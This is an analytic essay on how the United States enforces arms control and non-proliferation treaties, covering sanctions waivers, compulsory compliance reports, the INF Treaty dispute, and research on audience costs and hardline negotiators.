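In October Congress let the president waive many of the remaining penalties for a year. In October 1999 it gave him that power without a time limit and extended it to military sales. A series of waivers followed, the last on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

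The original law had made it hard for Clinton to forgive a violation alone, as intended, but no harder for a majority in Congress to do so. The members who passed the Glenn amendment in 1977 couldn't bind their successors, who answered to farmers and exporters and could repeal the penalties by an ordinary vote.

The 1999 law allowed relief for past tests but kept part of the threat against future ones. If either country tests again, existing waivers for that country end, and the president loses the power to issue new ones under that law and would have to ask Congress again.

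Congress has also had to loosen the Glenn amendment to make a deal possible. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the resulting penalties barred some of the aid that the United States might offer in return for dismantling the country's nuclear programme. In 2008 Congress gave the president a five-year power to waive several of these penalties to allow such aid.

### Ignoring the law

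A president may also leave a law unenforced without using its waiver. The clearest recent case, which does not involve a treaty, is a law Congress passed in 2024 ordering the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance did not sell, American companies that distributed or hosted the app would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January.

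Three days later Trump, newly in office, told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way, with binding agreements in place. He did not certify this. He renewed the pause in April, June and September, and the attorney general assured the companies in writing that they had broken no law. On 25 September Trump approved a plan for a sale.

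The attorney general was the only official who could bring a case for the fines, so his refusal stopped them. Both houses had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously, yet for eight months the president ignored it with little consequence. Treaty sanctions also depend on the executive branch, whose officials decide export licences, instruct American representatives at international banks, and investigate companies that break the rules.

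### What Congress can do in reply

One option is for Congress to declare the violation itself. A 2017 law required sanctions on anyone who made a "significant transaction" with Russia's arms industry. Turkey, a NATO member, began receiving Russian S-400 air defence missiles in July 2019, but for over a year the administration did not determine whether the purchase was a significant transaction. Congress then wrote into the annual defence bill that it was, and gave the president 30 days from enactment to impose at least five sanctions from a list.

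The administration sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency on 14 December 2020, after both houses had passed the bill but before it became law. Trump vetoed the bill for other reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The method worked, though it took 17 months and a bill with enough support to survive a veto. It also depended on undisputed facts, since Turkey had announced the purchase and received the missiles in public. A legislature would be less able to judge a case involving a secret laboratory or a contested sample.

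Congress can also write the response as a ban on spending instead of an order to act. Part of the Glenn amendment provides that "no funds" may go to certain kinds of assistance for countries that trade in nuclear reprocessing technology. Once the finding is made, officials comply with such a ban by doing nothing, which would defeat an order to impose sanctions. To press for a finding, the chair of either foreign affairs committee can demand a report within 60 days on suspected chemical or biological weapons use.

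The Constitution rules out the simplest check, which would be to let Congress cancel a president's decision by a vote he cannot veto. Congress used to write laws that gave one or both houses this power, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A president who has waived a punishment will presumably veto a bill to cancel the waiver, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

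The Glenn amendment avoids this problem by requiring Congress to vote before the president can waive the penalties. If Congress does nothing after a nuclear test, the penalties stand. A president who wants to lift them needs a majority in both houses, while under an ordinary waiver his opponents need two-thirds to stop him. Of the devices in these laws, this seems to me to make the penalties hardest to override, though it also has a weakness.

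 In 1998 a majority in both houses was not hard to find.

Congress can't count on the courts either. Anyone who sues the government in federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that the court could remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that individual members of Congress generally can't sue just because a law or an official has reduced their institution's power. The conservation groups in the whaling case had standing because some of their members watched whales and would be harmed by the killing. It is harder to think of an American who could show a comparable injury from the president's failure to sanction Sudan.

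### Do the laws deter?

In every case so far, somebody did what the law was supposed to prevent. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such cases give a misleading picture. If a threat of sanctions works, the government it targets never starts a weapons programme, and no sanctions follow. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose.

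A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 50 governments consider building a nuclear bomb, and the threat of US sanctions deters the 40 that depend heavily on the United States. The other ten go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show one success in ten, although the threat had prevented 40 programmes.

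Miller tested the argument with data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He dates the credible threat of sanctions to the late 1970s, by which time Congress had passed the Symington and Glenn amendments and Washington had begun to impose sanctions regularly. He found that sanctions after that point did poorly at stopping programmes already under way, but that states that depended on the United States for their economy or security became less likely to start one. The states that still started programmes were mostly isolated.

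The comparison between dependent and independent states makes the finding more persuasive than a fall in the number of programmes alone would. Other changes in the same years, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter controls on nuclear exports, don't explain as easily why dependent states in particular held back.

The effect of the laws is hard to separate from American influence in general. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb, and Washington can threaten to withdraw that protection without any statute. South Korea gave up its purchase of a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in January 1976, five months before the Symington amendment became law. The laws did not create this influence, though they may have made such threats more believable to other governments.

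India fits Miller's account fairly well. It had exploded its first device in 1974, before the laws existed, and it depended little on American aid. By 1998, American law prescribed penalties for testing and gave the president almost no discretion to withhold them, but India's leaders were willing to bear them and tested anyway.

Pakistan is harder to explain, because it relied heavily on American aid in the 1980s and still continued its programme. The waivers may explain this, since they gave Pakistan good reason to think that Washington would not carry out the threat while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. By 1998, the Pressler amendment had already ended most American aid, so the Glenn amendment had less left to take away. Clinton tried to dissuade Pakistan from answering India's tests, partly by offering to seek repeal of the Pressler amendment. But he could not promise how Congress would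 vote, so the law that made the threat of punishment believable also made his offer of relief less believable.

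## Do compulsory compliance reports stop governments from looking away?

Sanctions laws have no effect until the executive makes a finding, and presidents have sometimes delayed making one. Congress has tried to make it harder to stay silent about breaches by requiring an annual report on which countries are keeping their arms control agreements. A president who would rather overlook a breach must either leave it out of a document that intelligence officials have checked, or admit it and tell Congress what he plans to do.

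### What the president must tell Congress

The duty to report dates from 1985, when Congress passed one law on compliance with arms control agreements in general and another on Soviet compliance. Under the current version, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the report is due by 15 April. The secretary of state prepares it in consultation with the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the director of national intelligence must concur. According to the State Department (2024), the intelligence agencies supply the facts and the department's arms control bureau leads in judging compliance.

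For each disputed agreement, the department must describe the problem, assess the damage to American security and recommend ways to repair it. If the president reports twice in a row that a country isn't fully complying with its binding non-proliferation commitments, he must also assess what would compensate for the violations. These duties make a breach harder to ignore, but the president can still forgive it because the law doesn't require him to act on any of the findings.

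Administrations still found ways to reveal little. In 1999 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that the report had shrunk and that the new edition was three months late. The previous one had no unclassified mention of any specific violation of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Congress then required the department to list every open question about compliance, publicly as far as practicable, and to repeat the significant ones each year until they were resolved. Since 2015, if the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. U.S. law also requires the defense secretary to alert the president to any suspected treaty breach missing from the latest report.

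A president would struggle to hide a known breach from Congress altogether because so many officials are involved. He has more freedom over what the public reads, because the law allows classified annexes, and over how strongly the department words its findings.

The department's mildest wording is that a state's conduct raises concerns, and its gravest is that the state is "in violation" of its obligations. In the 2020 edition, it wrote that Chinese activity at the Lop Nur nuclear test site raised concerns about whether China was observing a complete ban on nuclear explosions. It was firmer about Russia, finding that Russian experiments had produced a nuclear yield and were inconsistent with the American standard for such a ban.

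These grades are useful when the evidence is incomplete, because officials who had to choose between guilt and innocence would accuse more innocent states or miss more breaches. They also let an administration describe a breach as something milder. Spring and Dodge's *Annual Compliance Report* (2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the opposite complaint about the 2020 edition, accusing the department of blaming other states on little evidence while the Trump administration was abandoning arms control agreements.

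### A sceptic inside the State Department

Congress also tried to influence who wrote the findings. In 1999 the Clinton administration merged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. The agency's verification bureau had checked whether states were keeping their treaties, and the merger put that work under a more junior official in the department's arms control bureau.

Senators from both parties objected. Owen Sheaks, who became the first head of a new verification bureau, said in the Washington File's *Key U.S. Official Discusses Arms Verification, Compliance* (2001) that they wanted an "independent voice" of at least assistant secretary rank. Inside Defense's *Congress creates new State Dept arms control position* reports that Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, fought the administration over this for nearly a year.

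The law that Helms obtained in November 1999 requires the secretary of state to designate an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. Under the U.S. Code, this official is responsible for the compliance findings in the annual report and serves as the department's main contact with the intelligence agencies on these subjects. The official also sits on most interagency groups that deal with them. The president can exclude the official from a group on national security grounds, but has to tell Congress in writing.

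Congress could create the office but not choose who runs it. The president nominates the assistant secretary, who reports to an under secretary and cannot punish anyone. This is a weak form of strategic delegation, since a president who wants mild findings can nominate someone inclined to make them.

A sceptical judge can also be wrong. Sheaks said in March 2001 that a lack of evidence didn't clear Iraq of keeping chemical weapons, because Iraq was good at hiding them. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It was reasonable to allow for concealment, but a judge who always reasons this way gives an innocent state no way to clear itself.

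The bureau stayed separate only until 2010, when the Obama administration also gave it responsibility for much of arms control policy so that officials would build verification into agreements from the beginning. Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* reports that Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted a "wall of separation" between those who negotiate treaties and those who verify them. But Rose Gottemoeller had already been doing both jobs, running the verification bureau since 2009 while negotiating New START, the successor to START, with Russia.

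In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would merge the bureau with the one for non-proliferation, leaving one assistant secretary instead of two. Current and former officials told Kimball (2025) that this would probably reduce the government's capacity in the field. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the reforms could give arms control more influence within the department, but questioned whether it would have enough staff and money. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, told senators in March 2026 that the department was now leaner and "better aligned" (DiNanno 2026).

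*NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw was running the merged Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation by June 2026. The position Congress created still exists on paper. Poblete (2025), who headed the bureau during Trump's first term, noted shortly before the merger that presidents still formally nominated someone for "Verification and Compliance". A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *To provide for the International Security Affairs authorities* would write the merged bureau into law, with verification among its duties.

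It is too early to tell whether the merger has softened any findings. But the official responsible for them now runs a much wider range of diplomacy, some of which will depend on the goodwill of governments he may have to accuse.

### Six years from test to accusation

The dispute over the INF Treaty is the best test of compulsory reporting, because the breach was serious and Congress pursued it for years. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

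Russia came to dislike the INF Treaty, partly because other countries near its borders were acquiring the missiles it banned. In 2005 Russia proposed that both sides withdraw together, but Washington declined. Frank Rose, who led the verification bureau until January 2017, thinks Moscow probably decided around 2005 to develop a new ground-launched cruise missile (*Consequences and Context for Russia's Violations of the INF Treaty*, 2017).

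Russia began testing the missile in 2008 and appears to have designed the tests to hide its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives American intelligence's later explanation of the method. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to a distance of less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could be fired from a mobile launcher to a range the treaty banned.

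According to *INF Treaty Impasse* (Fieldhouse, 2016), American officials did not conclude until late 2011 that the missile was ground-launched. They began telling members of Congress around then and raised the matter with Russia in early 2013. The State Department recorded its concerns in classified versions of the compliance report, but it did not publicly find Russia in violation until July 2014, after the press had reported the story.

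Some of this delay had a good reason. Rose describes more than a year of senior-level talks before the finding, in which US officials tried to persuade Russia to admit that the missile existed and give it up. Still, the annual report had not required the administration to disclose the breach publicly, because it could meet its duty to Congress in classified form.

The delay used up much of the response window, the time in which a response could still undo the advantage gained by the breach. If that window closed when Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, it lasted about eight years. The United States took more than three of those years to identify the missile and about two and a half more to accuse Russia publicly.

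### Congress turns up the pressure

After the public finding, Congress used the annual defence laws and a law on aid to Ukraine to press for a response.

| Date of law | What Congress required |
| --- | --- |
| December 2014 | Reports every 90 days, briefings every six months, and an account of planned military responses |
| November 2015 | A plan for missile defences and two types of strike weapon, even if the strike weapons would breach the treaty |
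| December 2017 | A programme to develop a conventional ground-launched cruise missile, with $58 million authorised for defences and strike weapons |
| August 2018 | A presidential determination on whether Russia was in material breach and whether the treaty's ban still bound the United States |

The U.S. Code required the president to report every 90 days on his efforts to hold Russia accountable and on whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. By December 2015 officials had taken part in some 60 briefings, hearings and meetings with Congress on the Russian missile. Congress also adopted a 90-day interval in 2015 for certifying Iran's compliance with its nuclear deal.

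The military was less eager. Arms Control Today's *Hill Urges Military Response on INF Pact* (2015) quotes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs warning against rushing into a military response while Washington still hoped to bring Russia back into the treaty. The House had proposed $25 million for new capabilities that year, but the final bill specified no amount. The 2015 law also gave the administration a way to avoid developing a weapon, since it required the Pentagon to develop one only if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended it.

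In 2017 the House went further with a clause that would have released the United States from the INF Treaty's missile ban if the president found that Russia was still in breach (Schneidmiller 2017, *Congress Responds to Russian INF Treaty Violation*). The clause would have come close to a mandatory response law, although the president could still have chosen not to build the missiles. Congress dropped it from the final bill.

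The Trump administration at first kept to the treaty. In December 2017 it announced economic measures and research on a new missile, which the treaty allowed, and promised to stop both if Russia complied. On 20 October 2018, Trump said the United States would withdraw. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply.

Talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019 failed. Russia offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly the banned distance. In return, it wanted the United States to prove that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly, and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. On 2 February the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended it the same day,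 and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The American position was reasonable if the intelligence was right, but if the intelligence had been wrong, Russia could have satisfied the United States only by destroying a lawful missile.

### Why did the treaty end?

Compliance reports and pressure from Congress made it hard for any president to forgive the breach quietly. But they did not restore compliance, partly because Russia had little to fear from the treaty's end. Rose called a unilateral American withdrawal a gift to Russia, because Moscow wanted out of the treaty without taking the blame. Steve Rademaker, who had held a similar post under George W. Bush, told Congress in 2014 that leaving would be "more of a reward than a punishment". If Russia expected to lose less from an American withdrawal than it gained from the missile, even the certainty of withdrawal could not have deterred it.

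New American missiles within range of Russia would have been a stronger threat, but the programme received its first money more than three years after the public finding. Few allies were likely to accept the missiles, and in June 2019 NATO said it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

Congress's pressure doesn't fully explain the American exit either. No law required it, and presidents had stayed in the treaty for more than four years after the public finding. Trump also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and was expanding its own force of intermediate-range missiles. This was an old argument. In 2011, three years before the public finding, John Bolton and Paula DeSutter, head of the verification bureau under George W. Bush, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should bring other countries into the treaty or leave it. In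 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for missiles of the formerly banned range to the Philippines, which also suggests that China mattered.

The change of president mattered too, but the timing fits a change of advisers better. Trump announced the withdrawal 21 months after taking office and six months after Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018.

Most plausibly, China and the new advisers gave the administration a motive for leaving, and the finding gave it a public justification that most allies accepted. In early 2016 Fieldhouse predicted that a future president, especially a Republican, would feel bound to go further than Obama had. Compulsory reporting probably made withdrawal easier to defend, but it is harder to argue that Trump would have stayed in the treaty without it.

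Congress has had less success using a reporting requirement to slow withdrawal from a treaty. In December 2019 it required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

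A public accusation does not always end in withdrawal. After about seven years of American complaints, the Soviet Union dismantled a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached another treaty.

### Can publicity make cheating worse?

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can weaken the rules it is supposed to protect. States keep to a treaty partly because they believe others do. News of a serious breach may convince them that cheating is common or that they need weapons of their own.

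Suppose a treaty has six members and one cheats in secret. The second would abandon the treaty if it knew of one cheat, the third if it knew of two, and so on. If a government exposes the first cheat, the second member leaves, then the third, until none are left. If it keeps quiet, the other five continue to comply.

Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders sometimes concealed what they knew of other countries' violations of nuclear non-proliferation rules because they feared that disclosure would encourage more. A government that says nothing about a breach may therefore be trying to protect the treaty, and a law that forces it to disclose the breach could do harm.

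Secrecy also protects the violator, which has less reason to stop if it knows its rival values the treaty enough to hide a breach. Pakistan continued its nuclear programme through years of American waivers and favourable certifications, and Russia continued testing its missile while Washington kept the matter classified. Allies are unlikely to help punish a breach they haven't heard about.

The INF case does not settle the argument. Publicity came late and failed to stop the missile's deployment, but private diplomacy had already failed. The danger of a chain of defections was also small, since only the United States and Russia had much at stake as parties. Defense Secretary James Mattis worried about other agreements, but he thought leaving a violation unanswered would damage them.

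Carnegie and Carson describe a possible compromise in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Governments often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. An international body that can keep secrets lets them share the evidence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The drawback is that states with large intelligence services gain influence over whom the agency investigates.

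The INF Treaty had no neutral inspectors to whom Washington could give its evidence against Russia. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and its commission for settling disputes consisted of the parties themselves. Washington could confront Russia in private, brief its allies or publish an accusation.

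## Do voters punish a leader who lets a breach pass?

A leader who publishes an accusation and promises to act on it may lose voters' support if he then does nothing. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. The prospect of it could discourage him from letting a breach pass, even without a statute or a hawkish official. Researchers have looked for audience costs for three decades, mostly in military crises, and still disagree about how much they matter outside surveys.

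### How a public threat can bind a leader

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. If he backs down, he suffers an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Leaders who are bluffing tend to back down early, so a leader who holds out gives the other side some evidence that he is not bluffing.

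The example from the opening section shows how this could work after a breach. The injured leader loses 3 by punishing and 1 by forgiving. If he has publicly threatened to punish and the audience cost is 4, retreating would lose him 5, so he punishes. A second leader, whose country depends on trade with the violator, would lose 10 by punishing it. If he made the same threat, he would retreat and lose 5, when saying nothing would have lost him only 1. He risks losing 5 by making the threat, while the first leader risks losing only 3. A violator that can't tell the two leaders apart therefore has some reason to believe a public threat.

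In Fearon's model, the outcome of a crisis, once it has begun, depends on which leader would be punished more at home for retreating. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, whose leaders answer to voters. Observable differences in military power and interests have no direct effect at that stage.

But would sensible voters punish a bluff, if bluffing sometimes works? Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, worked out what voters should do if they care only about the result. In their model a leader can accept the existing division of some prize or start a crisis by demanding more. The rival then offers a new division, and the leader accepts it or goes to war. When some leaders would leave things alone and others would start a crisis and settle, the rival's offer is

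x = y + (r_Q − r_S).

Here y is the leader's share before the crisis, r_Q is his chance of keeping office if he leaves things alone, and r_S is his chance if he starts a crisis and settles. In the model, he values office as much as the whole prize. If he begins with 40% of the prize, and starting a crisis and settling lowers his chance of keeping office by 10 percentage points, the rival offers him 50%. The penalty helps because it keeps weak leaders from starting crises, so the rival takes leaders more seriously when they do start one.

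### Silence is cheaper than retreat

In a dispute over a treaty breach, by contrast, the violator acts first, and the injured leader may never have threatened anything specific. If he keeps quiet, he has no threat to back down from. The penalty for backing down, which makes threats believable in Ashworth and Ramsay's model, also gives a leader who would rather forgive a breach a good reason not to threaten.

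A leader's public promise to punish a breach can therefore bind him only if he makes it before the breach, for instance when he asks the legislature to ratify the treaty. But he may have left office by the time a breach is found. Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and the United States publicly found Russia in violation 27 years later under Obama, the fourth president after Reagan, who had made no such promise when the treaty was signed.

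To punish a leader for letting a breach pass, voters must also notice it. Ashworth and Ramsay treat settlements that voters can't judge as a separate case. Some are secret, like the American concessions that helped end the Cuban missile crisis, and others are too technical, like the details of a nuclear negotiation. A leader who trades away a punishment in either kind of settlement may lose very little support.

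### What the experiments measured

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, produced the first direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. He told 1,127 American adults about a crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how he handled the crisis, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The difference of 16 percentage points is the audience cost. Tomz found that it was larger when the president escalated further.

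In early 2023, researchers repeated the audience cost experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. Respondents in all seven countries punished the leader for making an empty threat. The average effect was about half the size of the effect in the original experiment.

These results leave open whether voters would make a leader carry out his threat. As Ashworth and Ramsay point out, Tomz compared retreating with staying out, whereas Fearon's theory compares retreating with fighting, because a leader who has already made a threat can no longer stay out. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, makes a similar criticism and compares retreat with all the other options, including war. If war would lose a president more support than backing down, the audience cost does little to make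 his threat believable. The same is true of sanctions. American farmers, for example, objected in 1998 to losing wheat sales to Pakistan.

Voters may disapprove of a leader because he was inconsistent or because he threatened force in the first place. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the second reason a belligerence cost. To separate it from the first, they added a version of the story in which the president makes the threat and carries it out.

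Some invented approval ratings show why the distinction matters:

| What the president does | Approval |
| --- | --- |
| Stays out | 60% |
| Threatens and carries it out | 55% |
| Threatens and retreats | 45% |

Tomz's comparison would give an audience cost of 15 points. But 5 of those points are a penalty for making the threat, which voters impose whatever the president does next. Only the other 10, the penalty for backing down, give him a reason to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) questions whether the earlier experiments show that voters are defending the nation's honour. Voters may instead think that a president who makes an empty threat is incompetent.

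Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) studies a case closer to treaty enforcement, though it concerns a government that breaks its own agreement. He asked Americans about a president who restricts imports, and told some of them that this would violate an international commitment. The commitment mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade. If the same holds for punishing a breach, a leader's promise would do little to sway exporters who want to keep selling to the violator, or voters who already wanted to punish it.

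No published experiment seems to have tested how voters respond when another state breaks a treaty and their own leader lets it pass. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment in the seven-country study. People in every country were more opposed to foreign investment when the investor's home country did not give firms from the respondents' country the same access. This suggests that voters like to respond in kind, but it doesn't show whether they would turn against a leader who didn't.

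### What if the accusation was wrong?

A leader who has promised to punish a breach may later learn that there wasn't one. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested something similar in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). They found that voters punish a president much less for backing down from a threat if he says new information changed his mind, and that party loyalty made little difference.

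This is an advantage over a rigid statute. In the earlier false-alarm example, an override cost of 5 led the leader to punish a state he knew was innocent. If an explanation cuts that cost to 2, he does not punish it.

But the leader can give the same explanation when the accused state is guilty. He would then lose 1 from the breach and 2 in audience costs, no more than he would lose by punishing. A slightly better excuse would make him prefer to forgive the breach. Evidence about secret weapons programmes is often classified and disputed, so voters can rarely check whether the new information is real. Opposition politicians or intelligence officials can contradict him if they have seen the evidence and can talk about it.

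In a survey experiment, *Backing Out or Backing In* found that presidents lost support both when they threatened to act and then didn't, and when they promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Voters seemed to judge the unfulfilled threat more harshly, partly because they treated new information differently in the two cases. A leader who is unsure about the evidence might conclude that it is politically safer to punish by mistake than to hold back by mistake, although the experiment dealt with military conflicts, not treaties.

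### Do leaders make such threats?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly thought it unwise to make threats that left them no way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words, and they cared about the country's honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not interpret democratic threats as the theory predicts. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and reached a similar conclusion.

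President Obama's "red line" in Syria fits their account fairly well. In August 2012 he warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans in war. A year later an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Obama asked Congress to authorise air strikes but put the plan aside when Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons. For years, critics attacked him for breaking his word. Yet more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them in polls at the time, so he might well have lost more support by carrying out the threat.

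One reply to the historians, explained by Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018) in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, is that if audience costs were large, leaders would foresee them and never back down, so nobody would see a leader punished. They try to avoid this problem by estimating the costs from a model of repeated disputes. In their model, a country may back down today despite a large audience cost if it expects a lasting peace in return.

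Ashworth and Ramsay answer a different part of the criticism. In their model, voters care about outcomes, not consistency, and know that some threats will end in a settlement. These voters can still benefit from penalising a leader who starts a crisis and backs down.

These replies make it plausible that audience costs exist, but the difficulty for treaties remains. A leader who has promised "serious consequences" can send a diplomatic protest and claim to have kept his word. The promise would bind him only if it specified both the breach and the response, and the historical record suggests that leaders avoid making such promises.

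### Can Chinese leaders back down?

Fearon's theory implies that authoritarian leaders find it harder than democratic leaders to make believable threats. Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), arguing that an autocrat can face audience costs if members of the elite are able and willing to act together against him, and if foreign governments can see that danger. She analysed militarised disputes and found that democracies had no advantage over most kinds of autocracy. Outsiders find it hard to observe the party institutions that determine how far the Chinese leadership still meets those conditions under Xi Jinping.

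The Chinese government can also use the public to send a signal. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) compares two crises with the United States. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing allowed large street protests. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, it prevented them. Weiss argues that allowing protests shows resolve, because a crowd can turn against the government and is risky to disperse. She argues that preventing them shows Beijing wants to compromise.

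So Beijing has some control over its own audience cost, which it can raise when it wants to stand firm and keep low when it would rather forgive. This makes the audience cost useful in bargaining but much less useful as an advance guarantee that Beijing will punish a breach.

Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But vague tough talk raised approval even when the government then did nothing, and so did the argument that restraint now would bring success later.

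In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for Chinese leaders to retreat from a territorial crisis. Approval rose when the leaders presented restraint as part of China's peaceful identity, pointed to the economic damage of a war, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. Nationalist opinion therefore limits Chinese leaders less than they sometimes tell foreigners. Territory is also probably the hardest issue to back down on. Few people feel strongly about a technical treaty, and censors can keep a breach out of the news.

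### When both sides have promised

Public commitments become more dangerous when both governments make them. For example, two governments might be dividing a gain of 10, with each getting nothing if they fail to agree. If only one leader has told voters he will accept no less than 7, and would lose 7 in audience costs by accepting less, the other government's best choice is to take 3. If both leaders have made that promise and face the same audience costs, any division leaves at least one of them worse off than having no agreement, so the talks end in deadlock.

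In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar analysed how a leader can gain an advantage in a negotiation by publicly committing to a demand. When the leaders on both sides would be hurt about equally by backing down, each does better by making a high public demand, whatever the other does. Their demands are then incompatible, and both leaders are worse off than if neither had made one.

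A disputed breach can create the same trap. The accuser promises its voters that the violation will have consequences, and the accused government tells its public that the charge is a lie. A guilty government can then no longer quietly return to compliance without admitting that it lied, and an innocent one may refuse an inspection that would clear it because letting inspectors in would look like giving in to a threat.

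Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret. In private talks, an accuser can withdraw a mistaken charge, and a violator can stop cheating, before either has promised its public anything. A leader can also forgive a real breach without his voters hearing about it.

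## Do hardline negotiators and leaders make agreements easier to enforce?

Voters may never hear about a forgiven breach, so a country could instead choose leaders and negotiators who would want to punish one. Hardliners may win better terms from the rival, get a treaty approved more easily at home, and make the rival expect punishment if it cheats. Only the last of these makes a treaty easier to enforce, but people often treat evidence for the other two as proof that hardliners help with enforcement. The usual example is President Nixon, a long-standing anti-communist who visited China in 1972. His visit suggests that a hawk can win support at home for an opening to a rival, but not that he could enforce a treaty with that rival.

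### Better terms, or a later treaty

A hardliner can bargain well because the rival believes he might walk away. A hawkish legislature that has to approve the treaty can have the same effect, an idea political scientists call the Schelling conjecture. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that even a dovish leader has more bargaining power when he faces a hawkish opposition, because the rival makes concessions to keep him in office.

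Tough bargaining can also delay a treaty or make it harder to reach. Fearon points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that when they expect a treaty to matter for longer, it is easier to enforce but its terms are more worth fighting over. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to a state, and holding out for one year would raise that to 11. Holding out yields 44 instead of 50 if the treaty will matter for five years, but 209 instead of 200 if it will matter for 20. When both sides reason this way, neither signs. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms race better than theories that focus on the fear of cheating. By the same reasoning, a device that makes a treaty last longer could make it harder to negotiate.

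### Senator Jackson and SALT

The SALT negotiations show that a hardliner's success in shaping an agreement's terms may help little with anything else. In 1972 Nixon signed an interim agreement that limited new long-range missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States, although the American ones were more advanced. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, proposed an amendment calling for equality in any later treaty, and the White House backed it.

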